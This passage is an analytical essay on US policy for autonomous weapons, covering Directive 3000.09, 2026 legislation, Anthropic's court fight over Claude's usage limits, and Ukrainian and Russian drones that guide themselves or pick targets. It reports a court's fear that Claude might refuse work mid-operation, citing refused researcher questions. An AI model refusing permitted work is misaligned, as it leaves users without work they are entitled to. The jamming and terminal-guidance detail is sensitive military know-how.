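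Most of this dates from 2012. Garamone (2023), in the Pentagon's announcement *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the core as unchanged and attributed the revision to new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment. The 2023 text added requirements based on the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. It also created a working group to help with the senior reviews (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, since the 2012 list covered only crewed bases and platforms.

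The 2012 directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, defined an unintended engagement as damage to things that "human operators" did not mean to attack. The 2023 version replaces that phrase with "commanders or operators". Removing "human" matters less than it may seem, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so no machine can fill the role. The addition of commanders is more important, because the definition now allows for the intention behind an attack to come from someone who never touches the controls.

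### One drone, step by step

Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a square of desert ten kilometres on a side, spends two hours searching it for one model of mobile air-defence launcher, and dives into any it finds. The Army expects the enemy to jam its signals, so the drone has to do this without radio contact.

The drone is armed, so the directive applies. A person chooses the square and the model of launcher, but under the glossary a particular model of vehicle is not a "specific target group", so the drone is classified as an autonomous weapon. If its crew instead sent it after four particular launchers that a scout had just photographed, it would be semi-autonomous and could skip the senior review, even with identical hardware.

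The drone fits none of the exemptions because it attacks rather than defends and carries explosives. An earlier approval of a similar weapon might cover it, but this example assumes there is none.

The first review comes before formal development, which for a smaller programme begins after the preliminary design review. The three officials must verify that the design leaves room for human judgement, which here belongs mainly to the commander who picks the square and the two hours, presumably after studying who else might be there. They must also verify that the drone will finish within that time and area, or else stop or request more input from its operator. Since this drone cannot request input, its designers must show that it will break off at the boundary and when the time runs out. They must also account for the risk to anything that isn't a launcher, such as a lorry with a crane on the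 back. The officials also check the drone's safety and cybersecurity, the plans for testing it and for applying the AI ethics principles, and a preliminary legal review.

The second review requires more than plans. By then, the military must have demonstrated that the controls, training and tactics let people exercise appropriate judgement. It must have tested the drone against realistic countermeasures, which for this weapon would include decoy launchers. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it does something unintended. Someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or its data that could make it fail, and the lawyers must have finished their work.

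If the three officials approve, the drone enters service, and nobody has to approve any of its attacks. Whoever orders a mission must still use the drone with care and within the law of war.

The approval covers only the drone that the officials reviewed. The Army needs new reviews before development and before fielding if it wants the drone to search a town or hunt fuel trucks, or if a new recognition algorithm differs "substantially" from the old one. The directive does not define "substantially", which could cause trouble for software that engineers retrain every few weeks. It also sets no maximum search area, time limit or tolerable rate of mistakes, so two careful groups of officials could read the same file and reach opposite decisions.

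### The undefined standard

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticises the directive for not defining "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners generally want "meaningful human control" over each use of force instead.

The American government still holds, as it said in 2016, that the right level of human judgment depends on the setting. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it said that "appropriate" is "a flexible term" and that the level can vary even between functions within one weapon.

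The government is right that a single level would not work, but the Pentagon could still state a level for each setting, just as speed limits are set for each road. It could publish one search time for open desert and a much shorter one for places near civilians. If the Pentagon doesn't want an enemy to know how long a drone can search, it could keep the times secret and still define them inside the department.

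Past decisions could help define the standard, as court cases help define a vague law. But the Pentagon does not say which weapons it has reviewed, or which it approved or refused. Congress requires the defense secretary by law to tell the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

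The public knows less about whether the United States has such weapons than it did a few years ago. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) stated that it did not. The March 2026 edition states only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing them or has already done so. The wording may have changed because the United States now has such a weapon, or because the editors became more cautious.

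### Orders from above in 2026

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Liang took the order to imply that the Pentagon would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

In April the military revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance staffs follow when they choose and attack targets. The new version describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, an arrangement known as having a human on the loop. Doctrine does not approve any weapon, and commanders must still follow the directive. But officials who review a weapon before it is fielded must consider the doctrine for its use. If that doctrine already treats monitoring as normal, they may more readily accept monitoring as an appropriate level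 of judgement.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains President Trump's 5 June order to update the directive within 90 days. It also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

The memorandum does not clearly order a looser limit. It calls for rigorous testing and requires AI to be reliable and controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A supervised weapon could be controllable in this sense without anyone approving its targets, though a drone that has lost contact might not be. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", so the Pentagon could keep, tighten or drop the existing standard and still claim to have followed the order.

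Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, thought 90 days was too short. In his letter of 12 June, he put six questions to Hegseth and asked for answers within two weeks. Most concerned a risk that the directive barely addresses. American forces depend on bases and flight routes in other countries, and a host government might withdraw permission to use them if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in its country. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

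The 90 days ended on 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon had published no new directive, so the 2023 text remains the public policy. The armed services have not waited for a new one. On 1 October the acting secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Any of these systems that choose their own targets will normally need both reviews, and their designers don't yet know what the reviewers will ask.

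### The defence bill

A law would be harder to change than a directive. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. The draft would put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into law for the first time.

Liang reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology while commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" over force. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft also prohibits using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting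 as well.

Most of this comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill is stricter than the directive in some places and looser in others.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Three senior officials | Under secretary for research and engineering, before prototyping |
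| Approval before fielding | Three senior officials | The same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman |
| How long approval lasts | No fixed term, but substantial changes need a new review | Three years |
| Monitoring in use | No general duty to watch each weapon | People must consistently monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons |
| Weapons that nobody monitors continuously | Allowed after both reviews | Allowed if the secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised ones and no defence committee objects within 30 days |
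| Supervised defence against missiles | Exempt from senior review only | Exempt from the review and from the bill's general requirements |

The second-to-last row would matter most for the desert drone. Nobody can monitor the drone once the enemy jams the radio, so the secretary would have to conclude that it was safer and more reliable than a supervised alternative, and then tell Congress. Any one of the defence committees could block the exception, a veto Congress does not have over weapons today.

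The bill defines the standard less successfully. It sets two "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon belongs to Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and to Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The clause ranks risk but does not specify how much judgment either level requires. The bill prohibits lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the prohibition depends on a term that is still largely undefined. The committee's list of features, such as a way to intervene, gives reviewers something more definite to check.

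Reducing the three signatures to one is also odd in a bill about oversight, because it leaves the decision with the official whose job is to develop new technology. Liang describes the committee's version as putting the existing review into law, so the committee may have corrected this. The bill also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

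The House version defers more to the Pentagon, requiring it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues but letting it decide the content. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. Democrats in both chambers objected mainly to the war in Iran. That dispute has little to do with these provisions but could still prevent them from becoming law.

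Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with little time left to agree on a common text. Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reported that negotiations were still under way on 28 November. Congress had not passed a final version by 5 December. If none passes before this Congress ends in early January, the bill lapses and the new majority will have to start again.

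### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that July it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on what the contract called "lethal autonomous warfare".

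Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The dispute was more about what the Pentagon would be allowed to do in the future than what it was already doing, since it is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

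The argument escalated in late February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Defence contractors were also barred from using Claude in their work for the department.

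Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

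The difference is partly in how the laws are worded. The law in the California case concerns the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse to work during an operation.

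The evidence for that fear was real but fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents: Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic objected that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the second law as also requiring malicious intent.

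Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California injunction still blocks one designation, but the Pentagon can enforce the other.

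### Government and supplier

The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide how the military uses force. A company's executives do not answer to voters and may know little about the operation, and each supplier could impose different limits. Anthropic's limit was also hard to interpret, because "lethal autonomous warfare" is not a category in Directive 3000.09 and someone could read it to cover a supervised missile defence that also shoots down crewed aircraft. An officer should not have to settle that question with a supplier during an attack.

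This argument would be stronger if elected representatives had set the limit. Congress has not legislated on how far the Pentagon may rely on AI models, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that appointed officials can rewrite. A company that accepts "any lawful use" therefore accepts whatever the next version allows, as long as it complies with the law of war and other general law. If Anthropic had agreed in February, it would have accepted in advance a new version that the president ordered a few months later and that nobody outside the Pentagon has yet seen.

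Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse a use it considers unsafe. Manufacturers routinely do this when they state the conditions in which a product works, and they often know its weaknesses better than the buyer does. If Amodei was right about reliability, a weapon run by Claude should fail the Pentagon's own review before fielding. Anthropic's limit would then matter mainly if officials waived the review, rushed it or weakened its standard, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

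A supplier's refusal, though, gives the public little protection. It can delay a use that the company thinks unsafe, but it can't stop the military from buying another model. The Pentagon had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from several suppliers so that none can prevent the use of a system.

The two positions are compatible up to a point. A company can decline to sell its product for some uses, and the government can buy from someone else. The Pentagon also has good reason to reject a product that might refuse orders without warning. But it also barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and Trump extended the ban on Anthropic's technology to agencies that have nothing to do with weapons. These measures are hard to justify as a response to a restriction that Anthropic had stated openly in its contract. If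 the Washington ruling stands, other suppliers may decide it is safer not to state such limits, and the Pentagon would learn less about where their products are likely to fail.

The two courts decided only what two procurement laws and the Constitution's protections for Anthropic allowed Hegseth to do, not who should set the limit on autonomous weapons. Congress could settle much more of that question by passing a statute with a definite standard. "Any lawful use" would then exclude some uses, and a supplier would have less reason to write its own rules.

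## Delegating where people are too slow or out of contact

The most practical argument for delegation does not require machines to have better judgement than people. It requires only that in some fights a person cannot decide in time, or cannot reach the weapon at all. Work relied on it in 2016 when he made his exception for things that move faster than human reactions. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

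1. Some attacks leave a person too little time to decide, or cut the radio link that the person would use.
2. A late decision is worth no more than none, because by then the ship is hit or the target is gone.
3. People can set limits beforehand that keep the machine's decisions acceptable.
4. In these cases the machine should therefore decide, within those limits.

People use the same argument for delegating decisions to machines when a ship is under missile attack and when a drone is searching for lorries far behind the front. Its premises hold fairly well for the ship but less well for the drone.

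### How much time a ship has

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is quite close. From a height h, the distance to the horizon is √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radio waves slightly downwards, so engineers calculate as if the radius were a third larger than it is. With h in metres, the distance comes to about 4.12√h kilometres. A radar 20 metres above the water has its horizon 18.4 kilometres away, and a missile flying at 5 metres comes into view when it is still 9.2 kilometres beyond that. The radar can therefore first detect the missile at

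4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

The Houthis, the armed movement that has attacked ships in the Red Sea from Yemen, have cruise missiles that fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). At that speed, 306 metres a second, a ship has about 90 seconds between first detection and impact. A supersonic missile flying at 850 metres a second leaves about 33 seconds.

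Suppose an operator handles one target at a time and needs ten seconds to check it and approve the shot. One operator can then handle nine of the slower missiles or three of the faster ones. Against the sixty missiles that Work imagined in Brussels, the ship would need seven operators for the slower missiles and twenty for the faster ones, and no two operators could pick the same missile. These estimates are low, because part of the interval is needed to confirm that the radar contact is real and for the ship's interceptors to reach their targets.

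Real crews have had about as little time. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said in a CBS programme that the Houthis were the first to fire ballistic missiles at ships (Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). According to The Palestine Chronicle, which quotes the interview, Cooper said the missiles take about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and a destroyer's captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" of that to decide whether to shoot.

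But the captains did decide. Four American warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles when CBS News reported on them, and crews often had only seconds to choose whether to fire and with what. A trained crew can apparently make that choice for one missile, but not for many arriving together. Task & Purpose describes the Houthis firing twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours. That averages one every 43 minutes, which leaves plenty of time for people to decide unless the attacker launches them to arrive together.

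### Why ships are the easy case

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi missile got within about a mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. A missile flying at 306 metres a second covers a mile in a little over five seconds. A senior defence official would not explain why the crew had used the Phalanx when destroyers carry longer-range weapons (Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024)). The incident shows how little time the last layer of defence has, though someone might have been able to act earlier.

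The Phalanx is a radar-guided, computer-controlled gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. The crew switches on its automatic mode and can override it. In that mode, the computer identifies which approaching objects threaten the ship, aims, fires, and corrects its aim while the rounds are in flight.

Several things make this an easy decision to delegate. The target is a machine, and the computer can recognise it by its movement, without interpreting anyone's behaviour, because few other things approach a ship at 300 metres a second just above the waves. The gun's range is short, so it can only do harm close to the ship. Most mistakes waste ammunition, though mistakes about friendly aircraft can kill, as they did when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied planes in 2003. A late decision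 is also useless, because the missile will not make a second pass.

### Losing the radio link

The evidence about lost radio links comes mainly from the war in Ukraine. Both sides rely on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, call the link to the operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems.

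A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by broadcasting powerful noise on the frequencies a drone uses. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt much wider areas, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS, which draws on dozens of interviews. Hills and buildings also block the signal, especially as the drone descends. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, during which a lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

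Automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight lets the drone reach its target without a link to the pilot. In a version that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to Bondar, the pilot flies until the target appears on the screen and then flips a switch. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. The pilot can flip the switch before the drone enters the small jammer's range, so losing the link a few seconds later no longer matters. The module costs between $50 and $100. Simpler systems follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow, while The Fourth Law's software recognises the vehicle itself (The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*).

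Many drones in the war switch to AI control for the last 500 metres, Mother Jones reported in November 2026. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. The pilot has already chosen the target vehicle, so the AI only steers. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack during those 18 seconds, for example if a civilian car pulls alongside.

### How much automatic guidance helps

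Estimates vary, and the only careful count covers drones without the new guidance. Bondar took her figures from interviews in which several Ukrainian soldiers and companies agreed on them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, gave The Kyiv Independent preliminary results from one brigade that used his product. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters a figure for manual drones in 2024, which GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats. The count comes from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served six months on a Ukrainian drone team and recorded what happened to its flights.

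| Whose figure | Hits under manual control | Hits with automatic final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS's interviewees | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Azhnyuk, for one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% | Not given |
| Jajcay's team | 43% | Not given |

None of these people ran a controlled comparison. Azhnyuk sells the product and was also one of Bondar's interviewees, so the two most favourable rows may not be independent. The figures may also differ partly because the sources count attempts differently. Jajcay's 43% falls to 20–30% if it includes requests his team declined because of weather, faults or interference.

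His records do allow a rough check on the claim of 70 to 80%. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of his team's flights. Friendly jamming accounted for about 3% more, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%. If automatic guidance had turned every one of those losses into a hit, the team's rate would have risen from 43 to about 80%. The higher figure is therefore possible but close to the best that could be expected from beating interference alone, and for this team it would have meant slightly less than doubling the hit rate. Some drones would have lost contact before the pilot saw anything to lock on to. (Guidance might also have saved some of the flights that failed because the pilot missed.)

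A more formal test took place in September 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology programme, invited seven companies to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres and finish with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle twice in up to three attempts, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. A drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. If all seven drones had that hit rate, six or more would pass only about one time in sixteen, so most of these systems probably hit more often than they miss. But the published scenario does not mention jamming, and the test did not compare the drones with manual pilots.

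The ministry also announced that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since January. This is a count, not a hit rate, so the army may simply be using many more of these drones.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Final guidance doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, so both sides are experimenting with drones that find targets by themselves.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, apparently with no one controlling it remotely. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a *New York Times* investigation. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that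 struck the city was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code for the kinds of object it would attack. They believe an operator programmed the drones to fly to a petrol station, where the software would pick something to hit, such as a propane tank.

The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. So the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure rather than a bad choice of target, although a pilot might have steered around the building. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral, but the reporters photographed the computers in two other drones.

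Russia has used another drone model, the V2U, in combat since February 2025. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, infers from the drone's battlefield behaviour that it selects targets independently. It flies where jamming cuts off contact, and groups of V2Us appear to coordinate by recognising markings on one another.

Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister of Ukraine, said that Ukraine had also tested a system of its own against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes what may be the same episode, a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in which operators reportedly switched drones to a "Terminator mode".

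The largest use of machine target selection may be Ukraine's Hornet drone. Nick Brown, an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets "towards a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If no operator confirms the target, the Hornet meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Ukrainian ministry says a human makes the decision to use AI, but this could refer to either the decision to launch or the decision to strike a particular lorry.

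By late 2026, weapons routinely guided themselves onto targets that people had chosen. Attacks in which machines selected the targets had killed people and were becoming more common, but Meduza reported in August that machine vision was in use at scale only for the final stage. The Hornet may have made that report out of date, depending on what its operators do after launch.

### Where the shortage of time comes from

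A military's shortage of time is partly its own choice. The ship had 90 seconds because its radar was on a 20-metre mast. By the same formula, a radar in an aircraft at 3,000 metres would have a range of about 235 kilometres. That would allow nearly 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than four and a half against the faster one, provided the radar could pick the missile out from the waves beneath it. Aircraft and extra operators are expensive and not always available, but a navy that decides against them has accepted some of the time pressure its crews face.

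The time people have to decide also depends on the enemy. If one navy's automatic guns can defeat nine slow missiles, its rival has a reason to build faster ones or fire more at once. The first navy then has to automate more. Each can truthfully say that the other has left it no time for human decisions, and both end up with less time than they started with. A captain with a missile approaching still needs the gun, but this cycle makes lack of time a weaker reason for automating everything else.

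Jamming doesn't always force a military to choose between letting the machine decide and giving up the attack. Some Ukrainian and Russian units fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect, so the pilot sees the target until impact. But ten kilometres of cable doubles the drone's price, Jajcay reports, and the cable snags on obstacles and tangles if the drone turns back.

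Often the real problem is a shortage of people. A single FPV strike typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS, and Russia has roughly three times Ukraine's manpower. Learning to use the automatic functions takes between 30 minutes and a day, whereas the standard Ukrainian course for drone pilots takes about five weeks. The shortage and the shorter training are good reasons to want more automation, but they don't show that a person couldn't approve a particular attack. They would also support much wider delegation than the argument from speed does, because an army short of soldiers is short of them all the time.

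The premise that a late decision means a missed opportunity is also weaker in attack than in defence. Jajcay's flights took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions, so ten seconds for approval would have added about 1% to that time. Other weapons had already hit most of his team's targets. A lorry that escapes today may be on the same road tomorrow. Some targets are exceptions, such as a missile launcher about to fire or move, but a military would have to show that its targets are usually like this before using the premise to justify a weapon that searches for targets for hours.

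Machines can also save time while people still make the decisions. In 2021, Work described a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers, who gave the orders themselves but had AI assistance, beat veterans who had none (Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"*).

### Limits instead of individual decisions

A commander who cannot approve each target can still decide where a machine may attack, for how long, and what kinds of target it may hit. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose and struck its own target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. If such a map marks where the drone may attack, a person has made a general decision about all the targets in that area, but not a specific decision about each one.

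How much these limits protect people depends on what else is in the area. The Phalanx is limited to a small circle of sea, objects that approach very fast, and the minutes when automatic mode is on, and a civilian is unlikely to meet all three conditions. In Zaporizhzhia, three civilians died even though people had apparently set a place and the software had a list of target types. The place was a petrol station in a city, and the drone couldn't stay on its route to it.

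Limits on target type work only if the machine can recognise the type. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones, trained mostly on images from cheap analogue cameras, could tell a tank from a human but could not reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Such a system can be limited to attacking tanks, but not to attacking enemy soldiers. The enemy can also interfere with recognition. People in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones.

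Time limits matter most when the weapon is out of contact, because nobody can tell it that the situation has changed. If a ceasefire begins or civilians move into the area, a drone keeps following its old instructions until it strikes or runs out of time. Errors can also build up on the way. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong and endanger civilians or its own side. The expert preferred to have an operator guide the drone to the target area before it searched alone. This keeps the unsupervised part of the flight short but requires the link to last until the drone arrives.

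### When machines react to machines

Limits on one side's weapons do not control how the other side's weapons respond. If both sides automate their responses, an exchange could escalate before anyone understands how it began. Axios warned in its article on Work that speed could make a conflict "spin out of control". There is no well-documented case of automatic weapons escalating a conflict between two states in this way, so people usually argue by analogy with the stock market.

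On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated and traced much of the fall to one large automatic sale. An investment firm had told a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster, so the programs together worsened the fall even though each was following its instructions.

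The futures exchange's software helped to end the crash by pausing trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price of the futures steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares continued to fall for some minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

For weapons to produce a similar spiral, each side's automatic response has to trigger the other's. Two ships whose guns fire only at incoming missiles cannot start one, because neither will fire on the other. The danger begins when a system fires back at the source of an attack. For example, one side's air defences might automatically shoot down a drone that strays over the border. The other side's software then strikes the battery that fired, and the first side's software strikes the launcher that hit the battery. Each government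 may have approved its own side's rules without anyone deciding to start a battle.

The comparison with the market exaggerates the danger in one respect. Programs can trade thousands of times a second, but missiles take time to fly and launchers take time to reload. This usually gives people minutes to intervene, although there is hardly any such delay in cyber operations.

In other respects the comparison is too reassuring. An exchange can halt everyone at once because all the trades pass through it, and traders accept the halt because it binds their competitors too. Two armies have no such authority over them, and a side that pauses alone may be hit while it waits. Nobody can undo a strike, either, the way an exchange can cancel a trade afterwards.

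A military could still build a halt into its own weapons by letting a system return fire only a fixed number of times, say three, before an officer has to renew its permission. An enemy that learned the number could use up the permission with three cheap decoys, so the military would have to keep the number secret, vary it, or exempt the guns that only shoot down incoming missiles. Exempting those guns would add little risk, since they are the least able to start a spiral of escalation.

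## What follows if a rival delegates more

A ship's crew needs an automatic gun because missiles are fast, no matter who fires them. The officials behind the Third Offset also feared that China or Russia would choose to stop requiring human approval for attacks, that its weapons would then win battles, and that the United States would have to do the same or lose. None of these steps guarantees the next. A rival could delegate more and gain little, or gain a lot and still lose to an opponent that responded in some other way.

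### Kendall's challenge to Work

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, argued at an Army conference in Virginia in August 2016 that others would automate the decision to fire back, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He had recently seen an Israeli experiment with a tank that detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source by itself, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," Kendall said. "Others are going to do it."

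Kendall gave two reasons for expecting rivals that delegate more to have an advantage. First, Americans take care not to kill civilians, and an enemy who worries less about this can decide more quickly. Second, he doubted Work's view that people working with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. Work might be right for now, Kendall said, but computers keep improving.

Only the doubt about Work's view is about automation itself. An army whose human gunners fire without checking for civilians is also faster, and it needs no AI. Kendall also described American policy as requiring "meaningful human control", which is the campaigners' standard, not the one in Directive 3000.09. The directive allowed more delegation than he implied, so the gap between the United States and a less constrained rival was smaller than his warning suggested.

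The Army's leaders disagreed with him the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's undersecretary, said that competitors did not share American values but that the Army would not compromise its own. He thus gave a reason not to follow a rival, but implicitly accepted that holding back could put the Army at a disadvantage. RAND's commentary *Killer Robots* (November 2016) described the debate as a choice between defeat by a fully autonomous enemy and the loss of American principles, and found some truth in both fears.

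General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine, had a better answer. He said an artillery shell is autonomous once it leaves the barrel, and nobody can stop it if a school bus drives into its path. The Army handles this risk with checks before it fires, and Perkins would put weapons with far more autonomy through the same checks. Checks done beforehand need not slow soldiers down during the fight. The comparison works less well for a drone that searches for hours, because the checks go out of date while it flies.

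A Pentagon spokesman later said Kendall was warning that American care for civilians might become a disadvantage, not proposing a change of policy.

The best-known version of the worry is Work's question about how the United States would respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turn out to decide faster, "even if they're bad". People sometimes credit the question to Paul Scharre because he often quotes it. Scharre credits Work, both in *Ground Robotics*, a set of briefing slides that dates the question to May 2016, and in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Work may have asked it at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, where Defense One reports that he spoke about the Third Offset on 2 May.

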